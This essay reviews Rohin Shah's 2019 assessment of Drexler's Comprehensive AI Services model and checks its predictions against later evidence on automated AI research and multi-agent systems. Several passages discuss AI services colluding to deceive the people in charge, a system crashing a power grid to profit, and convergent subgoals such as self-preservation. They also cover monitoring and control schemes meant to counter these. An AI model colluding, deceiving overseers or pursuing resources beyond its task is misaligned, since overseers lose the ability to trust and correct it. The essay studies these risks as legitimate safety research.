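# Rohin Shah's 2019 assessment of Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

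## Drexler's case that superintelligence will arrive as a collection of services

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence might surpass people at every kind of intellectual work without any single machine doing so. In this model, general intelligence is a property of a whole collection of AI systems. Each system performs some task for a client, and some build new systems when a new need comes up.

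K. Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University. Drexler was best known for his writings on nanotechnology, but he had long been interested in AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee and around 1990 encouraged him to write up an idea for getting trustworthy answers from untrusted superintelligent machines. Drexler put off writing it up for more than 25 years. The idea fills one section of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of about 210 pages that the institute published in January 2019.

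Drexler wrote the report in pieces, which he circulated as online documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. He then combined them with only a modest effort to make the terms consistent, so the forty sections overlap a good deal. Many readers instead learned of the argument through a summary by Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley and editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Shah's post (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, appeared on the discussion site LessWrong on January 8, and the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* entry recommends it as "a very clear summary". Shah accepted most of the argument, but he doubted that a collection of services would keep up with one integrated system, and he doubted one of the reasons for thinking that services would stay free of long-term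 goals.

### The picture Drexler wrote against

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Nick Bostrom wrote at length about the risks of such an explosion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. These scenarios usually involve an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that can learn and do any task and that acts to advance a long-term goal.

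Formally, such an agent maximizes expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if by this rule, so theorists used it to model any sufficiently intelligent machine.

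Much of the fear concerns what Bostrom described as convergent instrumental subgoals, aims that would help with almost any long-term goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and gaining resources. Minsky had made this point to Drexler in conversation around 1990, saying that a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

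Drexler regarded reinforcement learning and end-to-end training as ways of building individual services. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. End-to-end training means training one model to go from raw input to final output, without intermediate stages designed by hand. For example, a model can turn sound into a transcript without a separate component for recognizing syllables. Both methods tend to produce black boxes, and some researchers, unlike Drexler, took their success as a sign that AI was heading toward a single very large one.

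Drexler did not deny that dangerous agents could exist. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, which revisits the report after the arrival of large language models, he called his reframing "additive rather than subtractive". He wanted researchers to consider other forms of superintelligence as well, because he thought agents had received too much weight.

### From automated research to a general collection

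Drexler's argument begins with the work of AI researchers, who invent training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for better network designs, and run tests. If AI will eventually automate and speed up every human task, as anyone worried about superintelligence already assumes, that includes the parts of AI research that people still do by hand. AI will therefore eventually automate and speed up all of AI research.

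Stated like this, the conclusion is hardly more than the assumption applied to a special case. Its force comes from the word "incremental", which Drexler puts into every line of the argument. Automation proceeds task by task, and none of the tasks requires a machine that can do everything. He could point to work from 2017 in which reinforcement learning found better network designs and training algorithms than people had, though people still had to define the possibilities to search, and he expected that to remain so for some time. In his 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings that govern a training run, a laborious job, would always need human judgment. He replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?", and DeepMind itself then published a method that did the job better than people.

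In Drexler's account, researchers build better algorithms and training methods into their tools, and the improved tools help them find still better algorithms. This recursive technological improvement could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. In his phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". He also argues that any technology that could power a self-improving agent must include a strong ability to develop AI, and that this ability would exist before the finished agent did. Developers would immediately use it in their ordinary research. Sealing the whole development process inside an autonomous agent would be an extra engineering problem, and he could see no advantage that would justify solving it.

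Drexler argues that people can guide AI research by setting its objectives, and monitor it for danger, without participating in the research loop, which can slow it down. Basic research also produces components, such as a better training method, that have no effect on the world until somebody uses them to build an application, and Drexler expects people to be closely involved in building applications.

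A collection of specialized, quickly improving tools can amount to general intelligence if some of them can create new ones. Shah defines a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Creating a service is itself a task with a bounded result, so a service can do it. A collection that includes such services can in principle take on any task. Drexler told an audience in 2018 that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

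Drexler explains how the system would handle a new request by describing a space of tasks, in which similar tasks lie close together and each existing service covers a region. If the request falls inside a region, the system passes it to that service. If it falls just outside one, the nearby service is a good starting point for further training. If it falls in a wide gap between regions, a more general and slower service trains a new service, so the first use takes extra data and computing time. The system can also draw on AI research systems that search for new designs, training algorithms and data sets. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, with similar things close together. Drexler cites a search method, used by the retailer Alibaba for product recommendations, that could find 100 near neighbors among more than ten million such lists in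 milliseconds on one processor.

Many requests, such as designing a complicated piece of engineering, would require a combination of services. One service turns the client's conversation and sketches into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into technical specifications. Others repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications, storing useful results in a library for later projects. The client sees one seamless interface. Drexler argues that an AGI agent doing the same job would need all of these functions too, but they would be hidden inside the agent.

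### Why a superintelligent service might be safe

Drexler's response to the concern that a collection of services that can do anything is no less alarming than an agent that can do anything has several parts. The distinction between learning and competence comes first because the other parts depend on it.

Intelligence can mean the ability to learn quickly, as in a child, or the ability to solve hard problems, as in an expert. The two go together in people, but an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Drexler points out that machine learning routinely separates them. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses rewards to train a system, which then acts without receiving any. Similarly, a developer can collect experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, train and test an improved version, and only then install it in every car. An intelligent system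 therefore need not change while people are using it, so they can rely on the same version the developer tested. Shah's doubt about long-term goals begins with systems that keep learning or planning after release.

Drexler's recurring example is translation. Translating superbly would require enormous knowledge, including chemistry for a chemistry textbook, history for a history of chemistry, and an understanding of human motives for a novel. Evidence at the time suggested that translation systems were acquiring some of this knowledge. Google had trained a single network on 12 language pairs without making it larger than its one-pair predecessor, and inside the network, sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of language. Even if this knowledge grew to a superhuman level, the task would still end when the translation was complete, and taking control of the world's resources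 would not improve the text. The training data and scoring set the limits of the task, without anyone having to define translation formally.

The translator is a persuasive example but also a convenient one, since it only produces text and does not otherwise act on the world. Drexler grants that it is an open question how many other tasks are like this. He also grants that many useful services, such as self-driving cars, are agents in the ordinary sense that they plan and act. But he claims that their goals can be as bounded as a translator's, ending when the car reaches its destination. He supports this with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If so, a very high level of intelligence can go with a very small goal. The usual subgoals of survival and resource gathering are useful only for goals that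 extend into the future.

Drexler expects harder training to focus a system more narrowly on its task. The components of an AI research system, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Optimizing a machine for one job strips away what the job does not need, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, if training rewards a bounded result and penalizes computing time and side effects, then capacity spent on anything else lowers the score, and stronger optimization removes more of it.

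That argument depends heavily on someone bounding the objective and penalizing waste. Drexler himself gives a counterexample, in which a reinforcement learning system has free access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause that fall. Optimization would make the system better at this, just as it makes other systems better at translation.

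Drexler also addresses the possibility that harmless services add up to a dangerous whole. He calls the case that a group of rational, utility-maximizing systems would amount to a single utility-maximizing agent "extraordinarily weak", although people had widely assumed this in informal discussions of AI safety. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions barely constrain a single service. A system that acts only once meets them automatically, however much knowledge went into the act, because it cannot contradict itself. A group can also violate the conditions even when every member meets them. Suppose three services vote on plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three services prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so no assignment of numbers to the plans could describe the group's choices.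 This example is a standard one from voting theory, while Drexler makes the general point that there is no canonical way to add up utilities across agents. A client can also put a question to one service and then to its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent.

This establishes that a collection of services need not behave as one agent, though it still might. Drexler considers the unintended emergence of agent-like behavior a real concern.

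### What developers could do with the structure

Dividing the work among services gives developers points where they can inspect the system and intervene. The individual neural networks may remain opaque, but they exchange information over channels that engineers design and can monitor. Drexler gives the example of a system that organizes food production. It would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it starts calling on services for synthesizing nerve poisons, that should trigger an alarm, and engineers can detect those calls without interpreting the networks.

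Developers can also limit the information that each service holds. A system's outputs can contain only information that was in its training or inputs, or that it can infer from them, and inference has limits. For example, a machine could not reconstruct an encyclopedia article from physics alone. Developers can wipe a system's memory between jobs. If they supply an ability from outside during training, such as a well-tested model of physical objects, the system is unlikely to develop its own hidden version, and every use of the ability becomes visible.

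Another safeguard is a model that predicts human approval. News, fiction, law and advice columns record what people do and what others think of it, so a system trained on them could estimate how people would regard a proposed plan. In his talk, Drexler recalled Shane Legg of DeepMind remarking that the classic disaster stories assume superintelligence without common sense, which the approval model would supply. The model would catch bad plans whose results someone had foreseen, but it would miss unforeseen side effects.

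Finally, services can test other services. Several systems propose answers, others look for flaws, and still others attack a new system before its release. Drexler uses the idea from 1990 to answer the objection that superintelligent systems would collude to deceive the people in charge. He argues that collusion is easy among a few similar parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. So developers should use many systems, with different training, different information and opposed objectives, and run each as a fixed copy that remembers nothing of earlier rounds. A single honest critic can then thwart the deception. Drexler also lists controls on information and capacity, but says he is not claiming that any one of them will be necessary or sufficient.

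### Prediction, recommendation and remaining risk

Drexler openly offers both a forecast and advice. He predicts that AI development will keep producing task-focused services, that automated research will speed this up, and that the collection of services will reach a superintelligent level before any AGI agent does. He advises developers to keep to this pattern deliberately, and says guidelines should encourage them to do so. He thinks it fortunate that the forecast and advice coincide, because a safety strategy is easier to adopt when the field is already moving in that direction. Combining them complicates later tests of the model, because if companies build broad, autonomous agents, that counts against the forecast but might make the advice more necessary. Drexler still considers the arrival of AGI agents likely "unless actively prevented", given how many people want to build one, but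 he expects them to come late, into a world already full of capable services that could help contain them.

Drexler does not present that world as safe, either. The services that make AGI agents unnecessary would also make them easier to build, and bad actors could use the same services as everyone else. Some applications would do harm because they are appealing, and he mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep people in conversation for as long as possible. In the preface, he says the model shifts attention from what AI systems might choose to do to what people might choose to do with them. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objected to this framing in the comments under Shah's post. Dai argued that deliberate misuse is only part of the trouble with people, since AI is by default likely to make existing human failings worse, and that Drexler's report gave such problems three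 short paragraphs.

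## What Shah accepted, and how those claims have held up

Shah wrote about Drexler's report twice in January 2019. His LessWrong post summarizes the earlier chapters, which he considered more important for understanding the model than the later ones on strategy. Within the summary, two paragraphs marked as his own opinion each explain one of his two doubts. For Alignment Newsletter #40, he copied only the description of the model and left out "the implications and critiques". He told subscribers that he "broadly" bought the view, with "a few nitpicks" that they could find in the post.

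The word "nitpicks" understates Shah's disagreement, which subscribers would have missed unless they opened the post. He agreed that services would come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected an integrated agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one. He therefore saw CAIS as describing a stage of AI development that ends when such agents arrive.

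In the newsletter, but not in the post, Shah also wrote that he was "still not sure how this should affect what research we do". Safety researchers were already working on preference learning, in which a model learns what people want from their choices, and on recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of a more capable system. Both help developers specify what they want, which they need to do for a service as much as for an agent. A researcher could therefore accept Drexler's whole forecast and continue the same project.

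### The claims he endorsed

Shah defended Drexler's forecasting method, which extrapolates from how researchers build AI systems now. One reader objected that the only general intelligence we know of, the human species, consists of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah replied that the development of earlier technologies was stronger evidence than human evolution.

He also accepted automated research as the route to rapid progress, which in his summary could amount to an intelligence explosion without any AGI agent. He thought services could become superhuman because developers can specialize them much more narrowly than a person, pool what many systems have learned, and build models without the size limit of a brain. He added that people might still need less power and data than services, even if services outperformed them at nearly every task.

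Shah was making his own case that superintelligence need not involve goal-directed behavior. The day before his CAIS post, he published *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, which he also summarized in the newsletter. He granted that there are economic reasons to build goal-directed systems, but wrote that these "do not have the force of a theorem". His alternatives included systems that infer and follow norms, corrigible systems (ones that let people correct them), and services that work in bounded episodes. One can describe all of these as maximizing some utility function, but Shah resisted that description because it brings back the worry that a slightly wrong function means disaster. He wanted safe behavior to be part of how the system reasons, so that this worry would not make sense.

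In a companion post, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, Shah considered the arguments for expecting people to build goal-directed AI anyway. One is that people have goals, so they may build machines that have goals too. Shah answered that the person and the machine need to be goal-directed as a pair, but the machine doesn't need to be goal-directed on its own. Another is that reinforcement learning systems already pursue goals. He replied that the mathematics describes them that way, but in practice they learn from experience and do little long-term planning. He mostly agreed that goal-directed AI could exceed human performance, though he thought other designs might too.

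Shah developed this point in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He said that training gives a network a collection of heuristics that tend to go with high reward, which it then carries out. He doubted the assumption, made in the classic arguments for AI catastrophe, that the trained network can be split into an objective and a separate intelligence that serves it. Asked why this would make AI safer, he replied, "I don't know that it does", and said only that it made him less confident in those arguments.

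### How confident he was

A commenter on the LessWrong post listed other ways the future might go, such as brain emulation and biological enhancement, and found it hard to justify much confidence in Drexler's model. Shah agreed. He considered CAIS more likely than any one of the alternatives, because it extends existing trends while most of the others require something qualitatively new. Emulation requires a complete map of the brain, and researchers had no such results even for a simple roundworm. But he thought CAIS was probably not more likely than all the alternatives combined. He gave no number, and both statements would be true even if CAIS had only a 30% chance and each of five alternatives had 14%.

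Another reader asked whether Drexler was saying that nobody would ever need to design a human-friendly superintelligent agent. Shah gave that claim "relatively low credence", but thought it much more likely that nobody would need to design a *goal-directed* one.

Shah took no position on whether developers should pursue CAIS as a strategy, writing that the question "seems hard and I don't have a strong opinion on it". He was replying to a commenter who argued that CAIS was worth promoting even if agents would win in the end, because bounded services would draw money and researchers away from building an unbounded agent. Shah answered that his doubts about performance were not an argument against trying.

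About two years later, Shah gave an overall verdict in LessWrong's review of posts from 2019. He put CAIS among the top 20 things the AI alignment field had produced. He had read the report three or four times because he found it hard to tell exactly what Drexler was arguing, and he suspected that he would now disagree with many of its framings. He thought the monolithic AGI that Drexler attacked was "a bit of a strawman", though still worth arguing against. He frequently used the distinction between learning and competence, and he stood by both of his original doubts. This appears to be his latest published verdict on the model as a whole.

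### Automated research in 2026

Shah and Drexler's shared prediction about automated research can now be checked directly, because AI companies have begun to publish figures. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Anthropic also reported in its stock market prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026) noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company did not specify what counts as a contribution.

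A company can produce far more code without making much more progress, so an outside estimate of progress is more useful. Staff of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The figures for code and progress cover different periods, but the gap between 45 times for code and 2 times for progress suggests that writing code was not the main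 constraint on research.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public case depends heavily on a combined benchmark score, and when METR included models from every developer, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the main estimate but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the publicly released models alone could instead fit a single jump with no other change of pace, which the internal models rule out.

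The models are also limited in what they can do unaided. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the research organization gave six leading models tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

Even with these reservations, the evidence favors the claim Shah accepted. AI is speeding up AI research, and it took over the work gradually, under human supervision, much as Drexler described. Each version of Claude is also a finished product that helps people build the next one, which fits his picture of stable systems building stable systems. The Decoder reported that Anthropic treats full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power limits the pace, as a further scenario. METR is less confident that the danger is far off. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section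 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

### Whether the services came first

Drexler also predicted, in Shah's summary, that automated research would arrive before any powerful agents capable of "arbitrary general reasoning". Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for office work and conversation, and Anthropic did not have to assemble a collection of narrow research services before research sped up. If generality defines an AGI agent, Drexler had the order wrong, or at least did not foresee that a general-purpose model would automate research.

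However, Drexler's AGI agent also acts to advance a long-term goal, and the figures on code and research don't show whether Claude has one. Claude works on tasks that people assign. In 2019, John Maxwell commented under Shah's post that generality and goal-directedness were probably independent. He argued that if someone discovered a single learning algorithm that worked for everything, developers could put it inside every service without making the services any more like agents. Shah mostly agreed, but predicted that somebody in such a world would build an AGI agent, because services would not yet have captured all the economic benefits. This exchange looks more relevant now than it did then, because large language models supply general ability without an obvious long-term goal, and companies quickly turned them into agents.

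The order of development matters because Drexler's plan for containing AGI agents requires a period when powerful services exist but such agents do not, so that defenders can prepare. Wei Dai questioned whether there would be such a period, asking why someone wouldn't connect a few services into an agent, or have services design one, as soon as they could.

Shah offered some tentative reasons. Existing techniques all produced systems that optimized over a bounded period, and it was unclear how to use them to build anything else. Machine learning was also very good at learning tasks and very bad at explicit reasoning, so he pictured CAIS as a world in which AI never matches people at explicit reasoning but makes up for it with simulation, more data and many trials. But he called the question an important crux and admitted that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

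The assumption about reasoning has held up poorly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mostly solved the test fifteen months later. METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Developers therefore have much of the general ability that Shah expected to come late while they are automating research. That leaves less time for the preparation Drexler hoped for.

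### Research on collections of AI systems

Few researchers took up CAIS directly. Vojta Kovařík thought this was because tasks and services are hard to define formally, and tried to make the subject easier to study in *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (2020). In Kovařík's simple model, each service takes inputs, produces outputs and has a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces. The services feed into one another, and people can take the place of some of them. Kovařík also classified possible research and listed open problems, including unemployment, blackmail and errors that many services make at once.

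Shah had hoped for something more specific to AI. He thought the list amounted to asking how to design a good society while technology changes, and that many different fields could best answer that. Kovařík replied that some of the problems were technical, such as preventing errors from spreading or unwanted agency from appearing. Kovařík also thought that most of the classic AI safety problems reappear in systems of services, either inside one service or across the whole system. That reply is partly convincing, but it also supports Shah's remark in the newsletter that the same research might be useful with or without CAIS.

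Drexler returned to the subject in *The Open Agency Model* (2023), which recommends dividing consequential work among AI systems that propose plans, others that evaluate them, and people who decide. By the end of 2025, the idea that general intelligence might belong to a group had new supporters. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler and argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent. These agents might form something like a company or trade in a market, where prices combine what each agent knows and the market as a whole can do more than any participant.

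These agents are less tightly bounded than Drexler's services, which affects the safety argument. Drexler valued the division of labor because it gave developers places to inspect and intervene, but Tomašev and colleagues think it could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed while people examine individual models. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the same concern and proposes monitoring whole agent economies for signs of AGI.

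*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models mathematically how this could happen. In the model, a population of agents can shift fairly suddenly from acting separately to coordinating in distinct roles. An operator can cause this shift just by improving how the agents exchange messages or by routing work to them better. Tests of individual agents would not detect the shift, because none of them changes. The model also implies that crude agents can sustain only simple arrangements, such as one agent writing code and another reviewing it.

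## Would one integrated system outperform a collection of services?

The recent history of deep learning made Shah doubt that a collection of services would perform as well as one integrated system. Engineers used to tackle hard problems with a pipeline of separate stages. A robot's software, for example, would estimate where objects were, then plan a movement, then work the motors. Each stage passed on only what its designers thought the next one needed. End-to-end training adjusts every part of one network to reduce errors in the final result, so the network can learn to keep information that no designer would have thought to pass on. By 2019 this approach had overtaken pipelines in computer vision and language processing, and Shah thought robotics was going the same way. He expected AI in general to follow, with integrated systems overtaking the services that came first.

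Shah and Drexler argued about this by email after the post appeared. Shah published extracts as a comment, with Drexler's permission, and called this question the main crux of their disagreement. He also stopped using the phrase "monolithic AGI agent" and asked instead whether AI systems would be opaque and well integrated. The new wording separates how well a system performs from whether it has long-term goals, since an integrated system might have none.

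### The argument by email

Drexler thought that AGI agents seemed more flexible and efficient than services because of "an illusion of simplicity". An agent that can drive a car and prove theorems must contain the machinery for each job and a way to combine them, even if calling it an agent hides this. Developers should be able to use any mechanism that combines skills inside an agent to combine services too. Drexler suggested that services could exchange lists of numbers instead of words, and that developers could train services together if they often work together.

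Drexler also doubted that success on single tasks showed much about general ability. He asked what inputs, outputs, internal design and training objective would suit one system that has to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research. At the time, networks had trouble transferring what they learned even between similar video games, so he saw no reason to expect an advantage from training one system on radically different tasks. He also thought a task's own training data would often leave out something important. Children chasing balls are rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a system trained only on driving data may not predict what they will do. A separate model of human behavior, trained on many situations, would serve the car better, and other services could reuse it.

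Finally, Drexler argued that skills in distant fields have few useful connections. A chemical company needs organic chemists and financial managers, but would gain little by merging their daily work, and whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of what either knows. He attributed this to the tasks themselves, not to the limits of human brains. As evidence that machines specialize too, he cited a Google translation network in which a managing component sends pieces of text to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts started with the same design and specialized during training. But the system was trained as a whole, and engineers did not assign the roles, so the example is better evidence for specialization than for modular design.

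Shah replied with the narrower claim that, for any particular task, an opaque integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services, given enough computing power, data and model size. He meant only performance at the task itself. He agreed that the collection of services would generalize better to conditions unlike those in its training, which would make it more robust and flexible. This is a considerable concession, because most customers also care how a system performs in unfamiliar conditions.

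Shah supported his view with analogies as well as the history of deep learning. Academics who work in several fields sometimes make contributions that more experienced specialists miss, because they bring a way of solving problems from one field to another. Psychologists have worked hard to turn our knowledge of people into explicit theories, but our intuitive sense of other people is still far better. Humans do divide up large tasks, but Shah guessed that this is because their brains are too small to benefit from a less structured approach. He suspected that the missing connections between distant skills had the same cause, though he admitted he didn't know how to argue for that. The analogies make his view plausible, but we can't estimate from them how much an integrated system would gain. Drexler could accept that some connections between fields are valuable, as interdisciplinary work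 shows, and still think that most are not.

Shah's point about safety is harder to answer. As developers integrate services more closely, they lose track of what information each service has and find malicious behavior harder to notice. Drexler's proposals for combining services would therefore weaken the safety measures that made services attractive.

One commenter asked why developers had to choose between full integration and full separation. For example, a language service might support text classifiers, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. Each could send its errors back to the language service during training, improving it for all of them. Developers could train some parts of a collection this way and leave the rest separate. Shah broadly agreed, and said he rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy. He expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret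 as the services adapted to one another.

Another commenter proposed measuring how much tasks overlap by connecting the inner layers of two networks, one that plays Mario and one that translates Greek, then training them and seeing how strong the connections become.

### A frontier that moves

In his review about two years later, Shah kept the objection but put it differently. He argued that for each task, an integrated system outperforms a structured one once data, model capacity and computing power pass some level, at least under conditions like those of its training. Below that level, the structured system usually does better. Harder tasks have a higher level. Since all three resources grow over time, integrated systems become the better choice for one task after another, while people find new and more complex tasks that only structured systems can do. Shah expected this to continue until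 AI reached human level and a little beyond, and made no prediction after that.

As an invented example, suppose a task has three stages and a modular system gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the system succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An integrated system that succeeds 70% of the time would perform worse. If a larger one reached 93% a few years later, it would replace the modular system.

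On a task with ten such stages, the modular system succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), while the integrated system that did better on the shorter task succeeds only 30% of the time. Developers will use the modular system until an integrated one passes 60%. Meanwhile, they can improve the modular system by adding checks. If these catch and fix half the errors at each stage, each stage becomes 97.5% reliable and the whole system reaches about 78%.

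The restatement explains why modular and integrated systems can succeed at the same time, but it is hard to refute. If a modular system wins a comparison, Shah can say that the integrated one needs more computing power, and he gave no dates by which integrated systems should take the lead on any particular task. The claim would be doubtful if modular systems kept their lead on some task through many large increases in resources, or regained the lead on tasks where they had lost it.

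### Drexler's view after language models

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In his 2023 retrospective, Drexler wrote that the technology had since "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single general model could translate, summarize, converse, write code and answer medical questions.

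Shah's clearest concession was that his argument about complexity had weakened. He had argued that an AGI agent would be harder to build than a collection of services because developers would have to fit every function into one system. He wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument by showing how a single system could acquire broad abilities. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He still saw no good argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable than services, but he expected people to develop them anyway.

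Even so, Drexler thought his abstract model fit reality "quite well". Companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and he concluded that "generality facilitates specialization". He cited *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, a 2023 paper in which small models trained for one task outperform much larger language models. Developers were also connecting language models to tools and to other models. He expected the best general-purpose products to use several models even for language tasks, and the most versatile services to interpret what people wanted and coordinate other models.

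He reviewed most of the report's other sections in the same way. AI was contributing to AI research without any system modifying itself, and language models could now predict human approval, as he had hoped. Fast recursive improvement in basic research had not yet happened. Language models had made the risks of misuse more urgent, and he found it far from reassuring that a model that can imitate many kinds of people could also imitate a dangerous agent.

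Drexler's defense depends on identifying services by what they do, not by how developers build them. The 2019 report already drew this distinction in a section titled "To understand AI prospects, focus on services, not implementations". But Drexler also made claims in the report about how developers would build broad systems. He called generality "a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine what generalization by one system across all of human knowledge could mean. Language models supplied an answer to his question about inputs and objectives. They take in text and produce text, and learning to predict the next word prepares them for thousands of tasks. They also weaken his example of the child and the ball, because a model trained on descriptions of both roads and playgrounds doesn't need a separate component to connect them. Shah was closer to the truth about how developers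 would achieve broad ability.

### Mathematics and translation

In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialized systems on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program for symbolic reasoning about geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Together, the systems scored 28 out of 42 points.

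In 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad with general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote got all 42 points a year later, the first perfect score by an AI model. The model was the lightest of the three in its family.

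Shah predicted this order of events. The scores don't isolate the effect of integration, because the problems changed each year and the later systems benefited from general progress in AI. But Shah's claim was that such progress would favor integrated systems. DeepMind did give its 2025 model extra training on mathematical proofs, so some specialization still helped, which supports Drexler's view on this point.

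Drexler's report includes an older comparison from translation. He writes that Google's network for 12 language pairs came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair networks of the same size, so the specialists were slightly ahead. Researchers later built much larger multilingual networks that improved on the earlier results. This fits Shah's moving frontier well, but all these networks only translated, so the comparison covers integration across languages rather than across different kinds of skill.

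### One agent or several

Drexler also thought that complex work naturally divides into parts, while Shah thought that dividing it loses something. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step only joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The researchers kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same throughout, and ran 260 combinations of model, team design and type of work.

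The table gives average success rates for one agent and for whichever team design did best at that type of work. The last column is the relative change.

| Type of work | One agent | Best team | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
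| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |

Across all team designs and types of work, the average change was −0.3%. The researchers' records of individual runs show why the results varied so much. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings, and another its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks, and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Because the budget was fixed, messages between agents also took up capacity that a single agent could have used for reasoning.

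The financial result favors Drexler, and the Minecraft result favors Shah. Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to become a disadvantage once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, a broader pattern that resembles Shah's frontier. The office tasks are a small exception, and the statistical model behind the estimate explains only 37% of the variation in results. But if the pattern holds, teams will lose their advantage on more tasks as models improve, and the leading models are now well ahead of the strongest ones tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

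The teams in this experiment had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines larger teams that develop web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, when the team had about eight members. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens, so total token use grew faster than the team. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the software, but the result suggests that a collection of agents can't grow indefinitely on work where everyone has to coordinate.

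### Whether copies of one model are services

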